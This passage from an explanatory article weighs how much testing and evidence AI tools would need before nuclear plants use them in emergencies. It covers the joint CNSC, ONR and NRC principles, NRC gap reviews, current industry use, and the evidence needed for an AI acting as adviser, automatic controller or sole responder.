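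The figure of 29 tests assumes that the earlier defences have failed, so every test must be a tube rupture that the automatic systems and the crew have already failed to control. Such accidents are more unusual than ordinary ruptures, probably involve broken equipment or misleading readings, and are hard to sample fairly. Defence in depth greatly reduces the number of tests needed, but it makes suitable tests harder to construct.

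British practice has long limited the reliability that assessors credit to safety-critical software. Littlewood and Strigini cite a 1991 draft guide under which assessors would never credit such software with a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 demands. A complete protection system may need a much lower rate. Their 2011 article gives 1 in 10 million for Sizewell B, a British plant that opened in 1995, and 1 in a billion for the proposed UK version of the EPR, a large European reactor. A system whose software is limited to 1 in 10,000 can meet such a target only if separate mechanisms provide the remaining reliability.

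### What regulators have said

The fullest joint statement from nuclear regulators is *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by Canada's CNSC, the UK's ONR and the US NRC. It sets out principles rather than requirements or formal guidance. It sorts AI systems by how much a failure would matter and how much they do without people. The autonomy scale, taken from the NRC's strategic plan, runs from insight (AI assists a person's decision) through collaboration and operation to full autonomy.

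When failure would be serious and people can verify the AI's output before acting, the regulators want a robust way of verifying it. When nobody can verify it in time, either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to limit the damage. An emergency adviser seems to belong in the first category, but that depends on how much time the crew has. A crew trying to work out which steam generator is leaking can check the advice if it has half an hour, but may simply follow it if it has only two minutes.

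The paper states that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component", and that most AI systems are so complex that testing alone can't give significant assurance of safety. The first statement seems a little too strong, because the zero-failure bound does quantify the failure rate of an unchanging program on a defined set of cases. But it is hard to dispute for a real plant in an unforeseen accident.

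The regulators therefore look for safety in the design around the AI. They recommend the simplest technology that will do the job, conventional systems that restrict what the AI can output, and independent layers of protection. They also warn that a program that keeps learning in service can quickly make earlier test results obsolete. No specific standard exists for a control-room aid, one of their examples. They would expect the plant to apply the standards for control rooms and safety software, identify what those standards don't cover, and manage the remaining risk another way.

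In the United States, the question of whether existing rules can accommodate AI has mostly received the answer yes. The NRC began a review in June 2023 and published it in October 2024, after examining its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), Matt Dennis, a data scientist at the agency, calls the regulations "fairly flexible enough". The NRC's own summary, last reviewed in November 2026, still describes the framework as generally sufficient. (Both this page and others now say "super intelligence" where they used to say AI, following an executive order of September 2026.)

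*AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) lists 71 guides with potential gaps. Some guides assume that a person will act. Testing programmes for new plants may omit AI, and rules on keeping a control room habitable need rethinking if nobody works there. The consultants who carried out the review recommended new guidance on several subjects, including safety systems that fail safely and systematic tests that cover rare events.

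By September 2025 the working group preferred to produce different kinds of guidance for different uses. Its least preferred options included writing new regulations and changing nothing. Dennis acknowledged that without guidance, applicants and reviewers would find it hard to judge whether an application was complete. "Generally sufficient" therefore means that the NRC could consider an emergency AI system under its existing rules, but the phrase does not specify how many tests a developer should run or which accidents to include.

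The NRC published its current AI plan on 29 September 2025, according to NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reported from the agency's workshop in September 2026 that a new version, covering 2027 onwards, was a few months away. Officials there spoke mostly about the agency's own office work. Caroline Carusone, the chief AI officer, said that for AI at plants, the NRC needed to understand what a system does, what the evidence is and how it could fail.

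International opinion is divided on how far automation should go. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *L’AIEA envisage d’accroître l’efficacité des centrales avec l’IA* reports that a 2025 IAEA publication consistently treats AI as an aid under human control, with demanding requirements for validation. The same article reports that at an IAEA symposium that December, Rian Bahran of the US Department of Energy suggested that AI could reduce the human share of managing and running a plant to 5%. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* describes other talks there in which AI would design, build and even run reactors. Xingang Zhao, a nuclear engineer quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025), expects the industry to refuse to let AI take control. These are predictions and ambitions, and neither side bases its position on reliability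 figures.

### What plants use now

American nuclear plants already use AI, but mostly for office work. *Действующие ядерные реакторы США подключили к ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of an October report in IEEE Spectrum, says that nearly all of the country's 94 reactors now have access to AI tools and that most have started to use them. The tools search archives, draft reports for the regulator and look up how other plants solved similar problems. Nuclearn, a supplier, says it has more than 65 American companies as partners. None of the uses described involves controlling a reactor, and the head of Atomic Canyon, which makes the NIVA assistant, expects operating decisions to need people for the foreseeable future.

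Generative AI has spread quickly in the nuclear industry. In November 2024, Diablo Canyon reportedly became the first American nuclear plant with on-site generative AI, according to World Nuclear News. By 2026, the early users of NIVA included Constellation, which operates 21 reactors.

Office tools can affect safety indirectly. The joint paper by the Canadian, UK and US regulators describes a hypothetical AI system that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine trips more often, the reactor trips with it, and the protection systems have to act more often. Doubling the demands on a protection system doubles how often it fails when needed, even if the system itself is unchanged. NRC's *Exploring Advanced Computational Tools and Techniques with Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, published in 2022, reports that some plants were already replacing the standard method of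 monitoring maintenance with one based on data analysis, and that inspectors needed to understand the new method.

A few products work with the reactor itself. Blue Wave AI Labs and the operators Constellation and Southern Nuclear developed a program that forecasts how close the fuel in a boiling water reactor will come to its thermal limits, the most heat it may safely produce. The American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* reports that the work won an IAEA network's innovation award for 2025 and that the industry lacked standard benchmarks for comparing AI products. Such forecasts are comparatively easy to verify because the reactor keeps running and engineers can compare each forecast with what happens.

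Tools that support operators in difficult situations are more relevant to emergencies, but they are mainly still plans. Nuclearn (2026) announced in August a collaboration with GSE Solutions, which makes training simulators for nuclear plants. Nuclearn intends to build "AI-assisted operator decision support" that draws on simulator data, while GSE will add AI tools for instructors to its simulators. The announcement includes no test results and no date for the operator tool. A plant-specific simulator should provide better examples than a generic one, but the tool would inherit the simulator's errors. Argonne National Laboratory also plans to offer its physics-based diagnostic tool, PRO-AID, to new and existing plants, according to Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?*, which summarises a newspaper report.

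Plants could start collecting better evidence, without giving any program authority, by running a diagnostic program on live readings and hiding its output from the crew. The 94 US reactors together run for about 85 reactor years each year. If the program raised no false alarm in that time, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate would be about one in 28 reactor years. That would be an excellent result supported by real data. But the same year would provide perhaps 40 trips and most likely no tube rupture, so there would be almost no evidence of whether the program could recognise one.

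### The evidence needed for three roles

How much evidence is enough depends on what happens when the system is wrong. The failure rates below are illustrative because no regulator has set figures for these roles.

| Role | Claim to establish | Evidence that could support it | What would remain doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser to the crew | Crews do better with it than without it | Trials with real crews, some with wrong advice, and silent running at plants | Accidents that mislead both the program and the crew |
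| Automatic controller under fixed protection | It fails less than once in 1,000 demands, and the fixed system makes those failures harmless | About 3,000 clean tests of each important accident type, with proofs for the fixed system | Accidents in which the limits are unsuitable or the readings false |
| Sole responder | It fails as rarely as a complete protection system, perhaps once in 10 million demands | About 30 million clean tests that represent real emergencies | Any accident unlike the tests |

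An adviser can do harm only through the crew, so its accuracy alone doesn't settle whether it helps. Suppose crews working alone mishandle 10% of a certain kind of accident. With correct advice they mishandle 4%, and with wrong advice 60%, because some of them believe it. If the program is wrong in a share w of cases:

share mishandled = 0.04 × (1 − w) + 0.60 × w

This is below 10% only while w is below about 11%. A program that is wrong 2% of the time on familiar accidents would help considerably with those, but it would do damage in unfamiliar ones if it was wrong in a quarter of them. The 60% matters as much as w does, and training or a clear display of uncertainty might lower it. The three regulators' paper warns that crews may ignore a good system, or may trust it so completely that they stop checking it.

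Only trials with people can measure such effects, and they are slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in failures from 50% to 25%, experimenters would need about 58 crews with the adviser and 58 without, whereas the Halden study had 14 crews in total. A trial of that size would be expensive but possible, particularly if several countries shared the work. The adviser is therefore the only one of the three roles for which developers could realistically gather most of the evidence within a few years.

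For an automatic controller, much of the evidence of reliability has to come from the fixed system that limits it. Designers have to show that the fixed system can prevent harm whatever the controller does. This is often possible for a planned change of power but much harder once the reactor has tripped. In an emergency, an automatic controller could therefore be used for a few well-defined tasks, such as keeping the cooldown rate within its limit while the crew keep control of injection. Each task would need its own tests and a demonstration that the fixed limits are enough.

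An AI that responded alone would have no such backup. A fast simulation code might be able to run thirty million accidents, but nobody could show that they represented real emergencies. People would therefore have to accept the system without knowing whether it was reliable.

Supporters of automation could fairly object that no crew has ever passed 30 million tests, or even 30,000. Half the crews at Halden missed the deadline in the complicated tube rupture, so if a program passed 29 fresh versions of that accident, that would be strong evidence that it handles the accident better than crews do. This would be a good reason to let the program advise, or perhaps take over a task that crews handle badly, but a much weaker reason to remove the crew. Crews also deal with whatever the tests left out, and nobody has measured how well a program would do this.

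Crews also differ from one another, unlike copies of a program. A misleading instrument can confuse several crews at once, but if 50 plants installed the same program, a flaw in its training would affect all 50. Once an emergency exposed the flaw at one plant, the other 49 could no longer rely on the program.
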